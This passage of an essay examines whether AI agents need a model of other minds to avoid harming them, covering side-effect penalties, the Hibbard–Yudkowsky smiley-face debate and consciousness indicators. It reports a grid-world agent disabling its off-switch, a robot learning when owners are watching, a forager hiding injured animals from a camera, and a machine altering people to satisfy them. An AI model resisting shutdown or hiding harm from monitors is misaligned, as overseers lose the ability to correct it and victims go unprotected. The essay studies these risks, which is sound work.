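If all three premises are true, the agent will not reliably avoid harm in new circumstances. Work on AI safety has long relied on something like the first premise. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that an objective covering one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

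Suppose a forager has 100 steps to live and brings back one unit of food per trip. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a nest, and each crossing injures an animal. A detour takes 12 steps and harms nothing. The forager can make ten trips through the nest or eight around it. Selection depends only on how much food it brings back.

| Circumstances | Food by the nest route | Food by the detour | Route that selection favours | Animals injured |
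|---|---|---|---|---|
| The animals do not bite | 10 | 8 | Nest | 10 |
| Bites cost 3 food in total | 7 | 8 | Detour | 0 |
| The animals bite, but the forager has armour | 10 | 8 | Nest | 10 |

In the middle row, the forager avoids the animals because they bite, though its behaviour looks considerate. Selection favours the detour only if the forager would otherwise lose more than 2 units in total to bites. By the same arithmetic, selection favours growing armour whenever the armour uses less than 2 units.

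The forager isn't responding to the animals' injuries, so how long the animals stay safe after the armour arrives depends on which proxy it evolved. If it dislikes being bitten, it goes back to the nest route at once. If it dislikes the smell of the nest, it keeps taking the detour until descendants without that dislike replace it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns of a similar problem in far more capable agents. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi might treat people well while that is the best way to get more digits. It would stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them.

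An agent with no notion of a rival can still behave with hostility. When two groups of vervet monkeys fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards, but Robalino and Robson point out that it may instead have called once by accident while losing, then repeated the call because it worked. In that case, it would have deceived its enemies without any model of their minds.

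The second premise needs correcting. Wang and colleagues' agents responded to other players' welfare without modeling it, because the designers supplied everyone's points. Something has to track how the other beings are doing, but it can be the scoring program instead of the agent.

### Ants and their nestmates

Ants seldom attack members of their own colony, which they recognize by scent, and nothing suggests that they consider what a nestmate feels. Neupert, Hornung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants*, describe how ants quickly and reliably tell nestmates from outsiders by the mixture of hydrocarbons on their bodies. An ant usually has to touch another ant with its antennae to detect this mixture, which biologists often say it compares with a template in its nervous system.

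The scent is a reliable sign of colony membership only while conditions stay the same. Valadares, Nascimento and Nascimento (2015), in *Foliar Substrate Affects Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles and Intraspecific Aggression*, fed four leafcutter colonies on two diets, then put them all on the same diet. The leaves affected the colonies' scents and the aggression between them. In *Wax On, Wax Off* (2011), Bos, Grinsted and Holman found that nest soil also carries scent hydrocarbons between ants and affects how they recognize one another.

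Evolved programs can develop a similar cue. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including some they had trained with evolutionary algorithms. Several of the trained strategies evolved a "handshake", an opening series of moves that lets a strategy recognize its own kind. The handshake helped them resist invasion by other strategies. They would presumably also treat a rival as their own kind if it happened to open with the same moves.

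Ants therefore show that a reliable habit of sparing others needs no model of their minds. They also fit the third premise, since they spare whatever carries the colony's scent, and that scent doesn't correlate with the ability to suffer. If ants can suffer, an ant from a neighboring colony can suffer just as much, yet ants attack it.

### Stopping at signs of distress

A cue that comes from the suffering itself should do better. Many social animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission, and James Blair proposed in the 1990s that people have something similar, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Blair, Marsh and colleagues, in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*, describe how it would work. A sad or fearful face raises the observer's arousal and attention and triggers the brain's basic response to threat, which usually makes the observer freeze,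 even if they haven't worked out what is going on.

Learning then extends the effect. A child who repeatedly finds a playmate's distress unpleasant comes to dislike even the thought of causing it, and so holds back before anyone cries. The review *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites evidence that a sad face can stop children's aggression.

Blair and colleagues hold that a child can acquire this aversion without representing anyone's mental states, but they think the child needs a model of other minds to judge that an act is wrong as well as bad. An earthquake is bad because it causes distress, but it isn't wrong, because nobody caused it on purpose. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had raised such cases against the original theory, which implied that everything associated with distress becomes aversive and so could not explain how people distinguish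 disasters from crimes.

The best evidence that moral judgement doesn't require much of a model of other minds comes from autistic children. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, tested 19 of them, aged 7 to 16, and only one passed both false-belief tests. Yet they judged hitting a classmate bad and sharing sweets good, much as typical four- and five-year-olds did. Their scores on the false-belief tests did not predict their moral judgements.

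A second experiment asked whether the children were simply reacting to tears. In one story, a girl pulls another girl's hair and makes her cry. In another, a boy goes to school in his pajamas. In a third, Tammy eats her own cookie, and James, who wanted it as well as his own, bursts into tears. Hearing that the teacher allowed these things brought the average rating for the pajamas to 0, on a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (fine), but hair-pulling stayed at −0.41. These averages were the same for the autistic children and the younger typical children. Both groups judged Tammy much more favourably than the hair-puller, although Tammy had also made someone cry.

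The cookie story counts against the idea that these judgements are a reflex set off by distress, because the children seem to have considered whether James had good reason to be upset. The results give weaker support to the claim that an agent can avoid harming others without any model of their minds. A child who fails a false-belief test has trouble understanding what other people believe, but can still know that the crying girl is sad, which the stories stated outright. Leslie and colleagues also used only two stories of each kind, and they measured what children said about hair-pulling, which may not match what they do in the playground.

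A distress reflex prevents harm only when the victim gives a sign that the agent can detect in time. A harvesting robot that stopped at every squeal would still kill a mouse that froze in silence or squealed too late. It also wouldn't protect a fish, which doesn't squeal, or a person hurt next week by what the robot does today. If stopping uses up time, selection would also favour robots with poorer hearing, because they would stop less often.

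A defender of cues could correctly reply that a model of other minds also relies on correlates. People can't observe another being's pain directly, so they infer it from faces, wounds and behaviour, and they make mistakes, particularly with other species. The third premise is therefore a matter of degree. But a model can combine many cues and make predictions that can fail. An agent that expected a silent mouse to be unhurt, and then saw it limp, could learn that silence is a poor guide, whereas an agent with only a reflex tied to squealing couldn't learn this from the limp because it had made no prediction.

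### Penalties on side effects

A designer could also discourage harm without mentioning victims at all, by penalizing the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The method that Turner and colleagues proposed, attainable utility preservation, measures change by the agent's own abilities. The designer gives the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards slightly discounted, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

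penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward used for learning = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, for which the agent could earn 10, 20 and 30 if it did nothing. An action that reduces the last figure to zero has a penalty of 30. Dividing by the total of 60 gives 0.5, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses 0.34.

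Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a person paces back and forth between the agent and its goal, and disappears if the agent bumps into them. An ordinary learning agent walked into the person. Agents with the penalty went around, though nobody had told them to avoid people. Most of them could predict the person's movements exactly, but none had a model of the person's mind. Their 30 auxiliary goals were random numbers assigned to the states of the grid, and as few as five goals were enough. The method probably works here because removing the person makes every state that includes the person permanently unreachable, which changes how well the agent could do at almost any random goal.

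This is the strongest case against the necessity argument, because the agent never has to know that the person can be hurt. But the formula protects the agent's options, and a being's welfare counts only as far as it affects those options. Suppose a robot can give a caged animal painful shocks and can stop at any time. Because it can stop, the robot can still reach everything it could reach before, so the three figures stay at about 10, 20 and 30, and the penalty is close to zero even though the animal is in pain.

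The penalty also counts gains as much as losses, so curing an animal could have as large a penalty as crippling it. Turner and colleagues counted gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, which would let it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Doing nothing never has a penalty, so the agent has no reason to rescue a drowning animal.

The simplest version of the method failed at this. In another grid world, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. An agent that did nothing on one step could still disable the switch on the next, so the formula gave almost no difference between disabling it immediately and waiting a step. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would have given 250. The agent disabled the switch, but a version that simulated the results of inaction several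 steps ahead did not.

Making the agents more cautious also works only up to a point. When λ was above 1, they never finished the tasks, because finishing ended the run and any chance of pursuing an auxiliary goal. Below that level, an agent will still take a penalized action if the reward is large enough.

Later work has extended the method. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 thesis, reports cautious behaviour in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows actions to be scored by measures other than Q. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and that requires the knowledge of other beings' welfare that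 the original formula did not need.

### How long a capable agent would stay ignorant

All these safeguards matter less if a capable agent soon learns a model of other minds anyway. Robalino and Robson asked when evolution would favour such a model. In their simplest game, you go left or right, and another player then picks one of two outcomes. Going left leads to outcomes worth 9 or 1 to you, and going right leads to outcomes worth 7 or 5. If the other player prefers the outcome that gives you 9 to the one that gives you 1, you should go left. Otherwise, you should go right.

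A naive player treats every unfamiliar game as entirely new and looks only at its own payoffs. Going by averages, it would choose the right-hand option and be wrong half the time. A sophisticated player has watched what others chose in earlier games, so it may already know which of these outcomes the other player prefers. In Robalino and Robson's model, new outcomes keep appearing and more successful strategies spread.

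The sophisticated player wins because it has much less to learn. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 100 million games of this kind but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare. Suppose the number of games played before the next outcome appears is the square of the number of outcomes so far. After 10,000 games with the hundredth outcome available, the players have met at most about 0.3% of all possible games. The hundredth outcome added only 99 new pairs, so a sophisticated player has had plenty of chances to see them.

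Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players who make the best use of this knowledge eventually take over, as long as new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate. The result holds even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage in every game. If new outcomes arrive too fast, nobody can keep up. If they arrive very slowly, naive players learn nearly every game, and the disadvantage of sophistication may allow them to do better than sophisticated players.

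In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) reached a related conclusion by simulation. They evolved populations of 50 small neural networks for 50,000 generations. The networks played either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game, in which a player does worst when nobody cooperates. Each network could gain or lose neurons, including some that stored memories of earlier rounds, and every neuron reduced its fitness. McNally and colleagues measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of neurons, as in the Price equation.

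Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising from the low level expected in a single meeting. Some networks cooperated until they recognized an opponent that always defected, then defected against it permanently. Others cooperated at first and defected later. As strategies became more complex, outwitting them often took still more neurons, which led to an arms race. The number of neurons measures capacity for complex behaviour, so the experiment shows selection pressure toward recognizing opponents' strategies but does not show that any network represented a mind. Populations with more neurons cooperated somewhat less on average in the prisoner's dilemma, and the difference was tiny in the snowdrift game.

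McNally and colleagues add that high relatedness may limit intelligence, because relatives can cooperate unconditionally and don't need to understand each other. Waibel's robots, which shared most of their food with clones and had no memory, fit this description. A designer who bred agents only among their own copies might therefore keep them ignorant of other minds for longer, but the agents would have no practice dealing with anyone else.

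An agent that deals with people whose wishes affect its success should learn about those wishes sooner or later, because, as Bostrom argues, better information helps with almost any goal. But he also notes that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect a decision. Similarly, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

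This leaves the field mouse in a worse position than the people who own the field. A harvesting robot benefits from learning when its owners are watching and what they will complain about, but not from learning whether a mouse feels pain, because the answer wouldn't change its route. Robalino and Robson's game and McNally and colleagues' simulation both concern other players whose choices affect the agent's payoff, and the mouse's choices don't affect the robot's. A very capable agent could therefore know a great deal about some minds and never learn about others.

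### Which kind of ignorance matters most

Whether a learning agent starts with a model of other minds matters little. Lasting ignorance of other minds is a real danger to beings like the mouse that have no influence over the agent, and to anyone in the way of a simple machine. Capable agents that work among people have good reason to learn what people want and feel, so the main risk is that they will know these things and give them no weight in their decisions.

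An agent with a model of this kind can do more harm than an agent without one. Suppose the forager without armour learns that the nest animals bite only when they are awake. It can cross while they sleep, avoid every bite and collect its ten units of food. This knowledge protects the forager as armour would, so it no longer benefits from the detour that kept the animals safe.

Some philosophers would object that such an agent can't have fully understood the animals' suffering, because full understanding would move it to act. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. But the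 thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open how often training would produce such an agent. Yoshida and Man's agents, which could see a partner's hunger and still let the partner starve, are at least a small example.

The two kinds of ignorance also call for different remedies. If the forager doesn't know that it is injuring animals, information might help, provided its evaluation already gives their injuries some weight. If it knows but gives the injuries no weight, more information only improves its route. A weight of more than 0.2 units of food per injury would be enough to make it take the detour, with or without armour. But the weight can affect its choices only if it can tell when an animal is hurt, which a forager that knows about the injuries already can.

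## Specifying which beings count and what is good for them

A weight of 0.2 units of food per injury would keep the forager out of the nest, but only if a designer had already decided what the number applies to. The designer has to decide which beings the weight covers, how the agent detects them, what is good or bad for them, and how much each one counts relative to the others and to the task. A mistake in any one of these decisions is not made up for by getting the other three right. The designer then has to connect the decisions to the agent's own learned model of the world.

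### Which beings count

A designer could start with a list of species. A list that included humans and mice would cover the wheat field, but it would leave out software and any being that nobody had thought of. The designer could instead count every sentient being, but would then need a rule for deciding whether shrimps and computer programs qualify, and scientists disagree about what sentience is.

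The philosopher Jonathan Birch wrote *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for decisions like this, which also arise with people who stop responding after a brain injury. His *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* sorts beings into three categories instead of asking whether each is sentient. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers could not responsibly ignore, and if they know enough to identify what might harm it and which precautions would help. Other beings may be priorities for investigation, and the rest are neither. Failing to consider precautions for a candidate is negligent, though precautions should be proportionate.

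Birch intends this framework to guide action while staying neutral between theories, and Lakhany objects that it cannot do both. Birch accepts that reasonable people can hold biopsychism, the view that every living thing is conscious, but excludes plants and single cells for lack of a kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. If the framework included all life, it could not guide action. The objection seems right, but it matters little to a designer, who can't stay neutral anyway. A harvesting robot needs some rule, and choosing one that lets it cut wheat means taking a position on whether wheat can suffer.

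The most developed method for assessing digital minds is to look for indicators of consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. For example, one theory holds that information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to the rest of the system, so researchers can check whether an AI system has such a workspace. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The method's 2025 version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses them to adjust how confident people should be that a particular system is conscious. Most of the indicators rest on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. *From cacophony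 to hierarchy* (2026) extends the approach to theories that also require a body or a particular physical material.

In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used 206 indicators to estimate the probability that each system was conscious. They evaluated each system from 13 points of view, ranging from established theories to the informal idea that something is conscious if it seems like a person. Every system started with a probability of 1 in 6.

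| System | Probability of consciousness, all views weighted equally | Range across the 13 views |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | 60–96% |
| Chickens | 47% | 20–82% |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 2–57% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | 3% at most |

Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the 8% as the chance that a language model is conscious, because it depends heavily on the starting figure. The update follows the rule

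odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if conscious ÷ chance of it if not)

For the language models, the ratio in brackets was about 0.43. It turns odds of 1 to 5 into a probability of 8%, but would turn even odds into 30%. The comparisons between systems are more reliable, since their order stayed the same whatever starting figure Shiller and colleagues gave them all. Under one view, humans got only 60%, which Shiller and colleagues attribute mostly to a shortage of good indicators for that view.

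Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, finds a deeper problem with such numbers. Nobody can check them the way people check a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days with a 70% forecast, because there is no set of AI systems already known to be conscious or not. The indicators come from research on humans and animals. Even if they worked perfectly there, using them on software would assume that they mean the same thing in a different material. Koch suggests testing part of this assumption on intermediate systems, such as living neurons connected to a simulated world. If an indicator stopped behaving consistently in those systems, its use on software would be harder to defend.

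The figures also concern consciousness in general, whereas a being is sentient only if it has experiences that are good or bad for it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions separate work by Campero on indicators for such experiences. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) sorts indicators that bear on welfare into five groups and uses the strength of the evidence in each to determine which protections people owe the system. An agent could follow a scheme like this before the science is settled, but it would inherit any mistakes in the indicators.

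### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

An agent that knew exactly which beings are sentient would still need a way to tell how they are doing. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognizer into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion that rewards them when people are happy. Hibbard called the result unconditional love for all humans.

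Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it was able to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied that this describes a reflex, not intelligence. He argued that a baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, and that these simple values grow into a rich set as it learns about her. An intelligent machine, he wrote, would similarly learn that human happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness.

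The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine is its code, so it does not examine that code and reject it for having the wrong effect. He added that the outcome looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted.

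Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with a small training set. Programmers label three pictures of smiles as positive and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. Both "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit all 11 labels. A machine that learned the second concept could easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a person, but it would still classify the smiley as positive. The programmers could add smileys to the negative examples, but they would have to do the same for every other easily made imitation before the machine found it.

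Hibbard (2006) pointed out that he had already revised the design so that the machine would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, guided by whether the people it currently recognized agreed. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine that can manufacture smiles can also manufacture things that resemble programmers saying yes.

Hibbard was right about recognition, and present-day systems would not confuse a smiley with a happy person. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he conceded a different error. By 2008 he was proposing that machines value people's long-term life satisfaction, and such a machine would do best by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. Better recognition would not fix this, because the machine would be correctly recognizing real, satisfied people. Hibbard considered the argument about smiley faces moot after this.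 The error he conceded is indeed more serious, because it applies to any agent that can change the beings it serves.

Cues can also fail when nobody is deliberately faking them. A language model trained on human writing produces expressions of pain and gratitude whether or not it feels anything, and people attributed feelings even to ELIZA, which followed fixed scripts. An agent that helped whoever expressed distress might help chatbots and ignore fish. This is one reason researchers study a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Several of the researchers behind the indicator method later addressed this problem in *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026).

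### What is good for them

Suppose an agent looks after a retired sailor who wants to sail around the world alone. It can choose one of three plans:

| Plan | Sailor's average mood next year, out of 10 | Sailor gets the voyage | Choices still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a daily drug that brings contentment and removes the wish to sail | 9 | No | Few |
| Sell the house to pay for the voyage | 4 | Yes | Some |
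| Keep the sailor ashore, healthy, with the house and savings | 6 | No | Most |

If welfare consists of pleasure, the agent should give the drug. If it consists of getting what one wants, the agent should arrange the voyage, though the sailor will be cold and frightened for much of it. An agent that preserves options should keep the sailor ashore, perhaps for life, since the same reasoning will apply next year.

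Each account has a use that the others lack. The pleasure and pain account is the easiest to apply to a mouse, which doesn't make long-term plans. The preference account counts things people value besides their own moods, such as a child's success after the parent has died. Preserving people's options protects them from an agent that has misjudged what they want, because they can still choose for themselves. But an agent that counts only options can overlook pain, as in the example of the robot and the caged animal.

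The preference account must also specify when preferences are measured. The drug fails if the agent judges it by what the sailor wanted before taking it, but does very well if the agent uses the sailor's preferences afterwards, because the sailor then has no unfulfilled wishes. Using the later preferences is the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. A designer can prevent it by counting only the preferences people had before the agent intervened, but this rule would also ignore the new preferences of someone who changed their mind after good advice.

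Animal welfare researchers face a version of this choice. Birch's criteria for sentience candidates rely mainly on evidence of pain. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that legal protections should cover more than pain. For example, a hen in a bare cage could be badly off without being in pain. The paper recommends describing an animal's conscious experience in five dimensions.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that no single utility function can capture what organisms value, because their ways of telling good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different circumstances. This fits Singh and colleagues' agents, which needed a thirst penalty that the fitness measure did not contain. The argument is a good reason to distrust any simple formula for welfare. But the agent still has to choose a plan for the sailor, and choosing one ranks it above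 the others even if no one has written down a ranking.

### How much each being counts

Suppose an agent can spare either one person a harm of 10 units or a million copies of a program a harm of 0.1 units each, and the program has a 0.1% chance of being sentient. The expected benefit to the copies is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100 units, ten times the person's. But either all the copies are sentient or none are, so choosing them means a 99.9% chance of helping nobody and a 0.1% chance of preventing 100,000 units of harm.

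Someone who most fears the worst outcome will protect the copies, while someone who most fears helping nobody will protect the person. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between these forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies. Zuradzki also thinks Birch's priority on avoiding missed cases of sentience needs a separate justification in each area. A false alarm about shrimps might lead to unnecessary fishing rules, while one about software could divert help from people to an unlimited number of copies.

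The designer could ignore any being whose probability of sentience falls below 1%. The person would then get the agent's help, but a being at 0.9% would have no protection, and a company could escape its duties by keeping its systems just below the threshold. Graded weights avoid the abrupt cutoff but bring back the problem of numbers.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* mentions an even harder case, a tiny agent whose happiness counter stands at a googolplex, a number with too many digits to write out. An agent that simply adds up happiness would give this one program more weight than everybody else combined. Limiting each being's welfare to between −1 and 1 solves that case but not the problem of copying, because a million happy programs would still count for up to a million.

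Maximising total welfare can also mean replacing people. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's other essays suggested destroying everyone alive and replacing them with happier versions, which would produce more happiness with fewer resources. The designer could rule this out by counting only beings that already exist, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid creating miserable ones. A better rule might forbid killing the living, even if that would raise total welfare, while still counting the suffering of anyone the agent might create.

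Rough weights can be enough for weighing beings against the task. Suppose a robot is harvesting a wheat field worth 100 units, and harvesting at full speed kills 300 mice. Harvesting slowly lets most of the mice run away, so it kills only 50, but it lowers the value of the harvest to 95 units. The robot will slow down if each mouse counts for more than 0.02 units, and will give up the harvest only if each counts for more than 1.9. A designer unsure whether the right figure is 0.1 or 1 would get the same behaviour from either. Rough weights work here because harvesting slowly saves most of the mice and most of the value. The exact weight would matter much more if the robot had to choose between killing all 300 mice and leaving the wheat.

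### Attaching value to something the agent has learned

Even a designer who has made all these decisions well still has to connect them to what the agent knows. Yoshida and Man could refer directly to the Partner's energy in the reward, but an agent that learns about the world for itself has no such labelled quantity. Its knowledge may consist of billions of weights, and the designer has to find whatever among them corresponds to a mouse's pain and attach a value to it.

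Even a successful attachment may not last. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents that replace their ontology, the set of things and states they use to describe the world. A goal that refers to something in the old ontology may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this. De Blanc argues that designers need a well-defined procedure for doing so.

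For example, the forager might start with a model in which each nest animal is either "injured" or "well", and lose 0.2 units for every animal that becomes injured. It then learns a better model, with separate variables for tissue damage, limping and nerve activity. These three have always occurred together in the forager's experience, so any of them could replace "injured" in its goal. But an injured animal under anaesthetic has tissue damage without pain, and one that freezes in fear may be in pain without limping. Neither the old goal nor the forager's past experience determines which variable the 0.2-unit loss should now depend on.

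In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining an agent's goal in terms of the model it learns of its environment. Unlike an agent rewarded for a recognizer's output, an agent that values the modelled state of an animal gains nothing by covering its camera, because it still expects the animal behind the cover to be hurt. But the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model, and so has to make assumptions about what the model will contain.

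John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why people can't just tell an agent which outcomes they prefer instead of specifying which beings count and what is good for them. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they care about the genocide. People's values depend on latent variables, which are things they believe in but cannot directly observe. *the pointers problem distilled* gives other people's inner experience as an example, along with beings that nobody knows exist. An AI that learned only from the rankings would learn that suffering is acceptable as long as nobody sees it.

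Breeder selection has the same weakness. Suppose a breeder deducts 0.3 units from a forager's score for every injured animal that shows up on camera. A forager that goes through the nest collects 10 units, loses 3, and scores 7. One that takes the detour scores 8. But a forager that goes through the nest and spends 0.5 units covering the injured animals with leaves scores 9.5, so its descendants replace the others.

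Hibbard thinks people are too pessimistic about this kind of learning. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argues that people who live close to one another for a long time learn what the others value, and that more intelligent machines should be able to learn it too. Machines could plausibly acquire this knowledge. Language models already have a detailed concept of pain, which makes it more likely that a designer could use such a concept to specify what an agent should value. The designer would still have to make the agent value the absence of pain rather than whatever leads people to report that there is none.

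### How a genome might do it

The same problem arises for human genes. Byrnes, most recently in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns its concepts from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that the genes specify. People react strongly to insults, so something connects the learned concept of an insult to these reactions. But the genes cannot specify which neurons will represent that concept, because the neurons differ from person to person and the concept takes years to form.

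Byrnes proposes that the genes supply crude detectors and a way of learning from them. A simplified version would work like this:

1. An innate visual circuit responds to a rough pattern, such as something that looks like a face.
2. The brainstem directs attention to it and temporarily speeds up learning.
3. The amygdala learns which activity in the cortex goes along with the detector's signal.
4. Later, the same activity in the cortex can set off the innate reaction without a face in view, for example when the person only thinks about a friend.

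The genes only have to specify a detector that is right often enough to train the rest, not a definition of a person. The detector often makes mistakes, which may be part of why puppies and dolls arouse parental feelings. The learning also has to continue throughout life, because concepts in the cortex keep changing and the connection would otherwise go out of date. This partly answers de Blanc's problem, because an agent that kept training the connection would not have to translate its goal all at once when its ontology changed.

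Hibbard's 2004 revision had a similar structure, with a recognition ability that the machine constantly relearns. As with the brain's method, whoever controls the crude detector's input controls what the agent learns to value. People tolerate this weakness because they have limited ability to fill their surroundings with artificial faces.

A reader commenting on Byrnes's article online considered how part of the mind might try to escape the discomfort of another person's pain. It could separate the thought "she feels pain" from the concept of pain, but seeing real faces would keep restoring the link. The reader predicted that the separation might succeed in someone who saw no faces for months. The mind could also avoid the thought altogether, and regularly seeing real faces does less to prevent that.

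Byrnes calls the account a sketch, and testing it would require experiments that trace these connections in the brain. If it is roughly correct, evolution produced a way to attach drives to concepts that could not be specified in advance. Engineers could copy the method, but the detectors took a very long time to evolve, and they worked among people who could not redesign their environment.

### When a model might itself be sentient

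A designer will usually want the agent to have better models of other minds, since an agent with better models is harder to fool. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) describes a danger of such models. People learned to predict the planets accurately only when they began to calculate the positions of simplified planets moment by moment. An AI that wanted to predict a person very accurately might do the same with a simplified version of that person, and its model might be detailed enough to be a person too. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reasons as the original person.

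To understand people better, the AI might consider many such models and delete each one when its predictions failed. If it tried 1,000 models for each of a million people, it would create a billion. Even if only one in a million of them was sentient, it would have killed 1,000 sentient beings.

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a test that the AI applies to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every person, but may also return 1 for many things that are not people. A 0 therefore means that the model is definitely not a person, and the AI runs only models that get a 0. A test that always returned 1 would be safe but useless, because the AI could never run a model. Butnaru points out that a useful test has to return 0 for some models that predict people acceptably well, and that running the test must not itself create a mind. Yudkowsky had only trivial tests to offer.

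When a commenter asked why a friendly AI couldn't solve the problem itself, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Another commenter suggested that an AI could still reason about the general properties of a model it was forbidden to run. Shiller and colleagues' indicators are a poor substitute for the test because they give even ELIZA a small probability of being conscious, and so never return a definite 0.

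The danger depends on how much detail good prediction requires. An agent can often treat someone decently with a very simple model, such as the single number for hunger that Yoshida and Man's agents estimated from an expression. A commenter thought personhood comes in degrees. That would make the simplest models less worrying but leave no clear point at which a model becomes safe to delete.

Evolving agents in simulation raises the same worry on a larger scale. A thousand rounds at Sarkar and colleagues' largest population size would produce about a billion variants, most of which would fail the selection criterion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that we need not worry about AI systems suffering, because they lack an organism's drive to maintain itself. Whether or not this argument holds for chatbots, it is least reassuring about evolved organisms like Ackley and Littman's, which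 had to keep themselves alive and inherited a way of evaluating their own situation.

A designer also cannot tell from the rewards whether such a life is bad. A hungry and thirsty agent in Singh and colleagues' first world received −0.05 per step. Adding 1 to every reward would change this to 0.95 but leave the agent's best behaviour the same, because every life in that experiment had the same length. So if these agents felt anything, the negative reward would not show that the feeling was unpleasant.

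Anyone who wants to evolve concern also has to decide how detailed to make the simulated victims. Selection can favour agents that spare mice only if the simulation contains mice they could hurt, and most agents will hurt them in the early rounds. If the simulated mice are detailed enough to suffer, the training itself does great harm. Using mice too crude to suffer avoids this, but the agents may then learn to spare something that is programmed to squeal and has little in common with a real mouse.

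## Ways to build concern for others into an agent

A designer who has decided which beings count, and how much, can build that decision into the selection criterion, the lifetime reward, the agent's internal representations, or the world in which selection takes place. Researchers have proposed methods for each, but most experiments so far use small grid worlds or short text scenarios.

### Where to put the weight

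For the forager that can either cross a nest or walk around it, the simplest considerate reward is

reward = food − w × animals injured

With the earlier figures, the nest route scores 10 − 10w and the detour scores 8, so the detour scores higher once w exceeds 0.2. Suppose the designer sets w at 0.3 to leave a margin, and the forager then finds richer food.

| Food per trip | Reward by the nest route | Reward by the detour | What the forager does | Weight needed for the detour |
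|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | Takes the detour | More than 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | Either | More than 0.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 24 | Crosses the nest | More than 0.6 |

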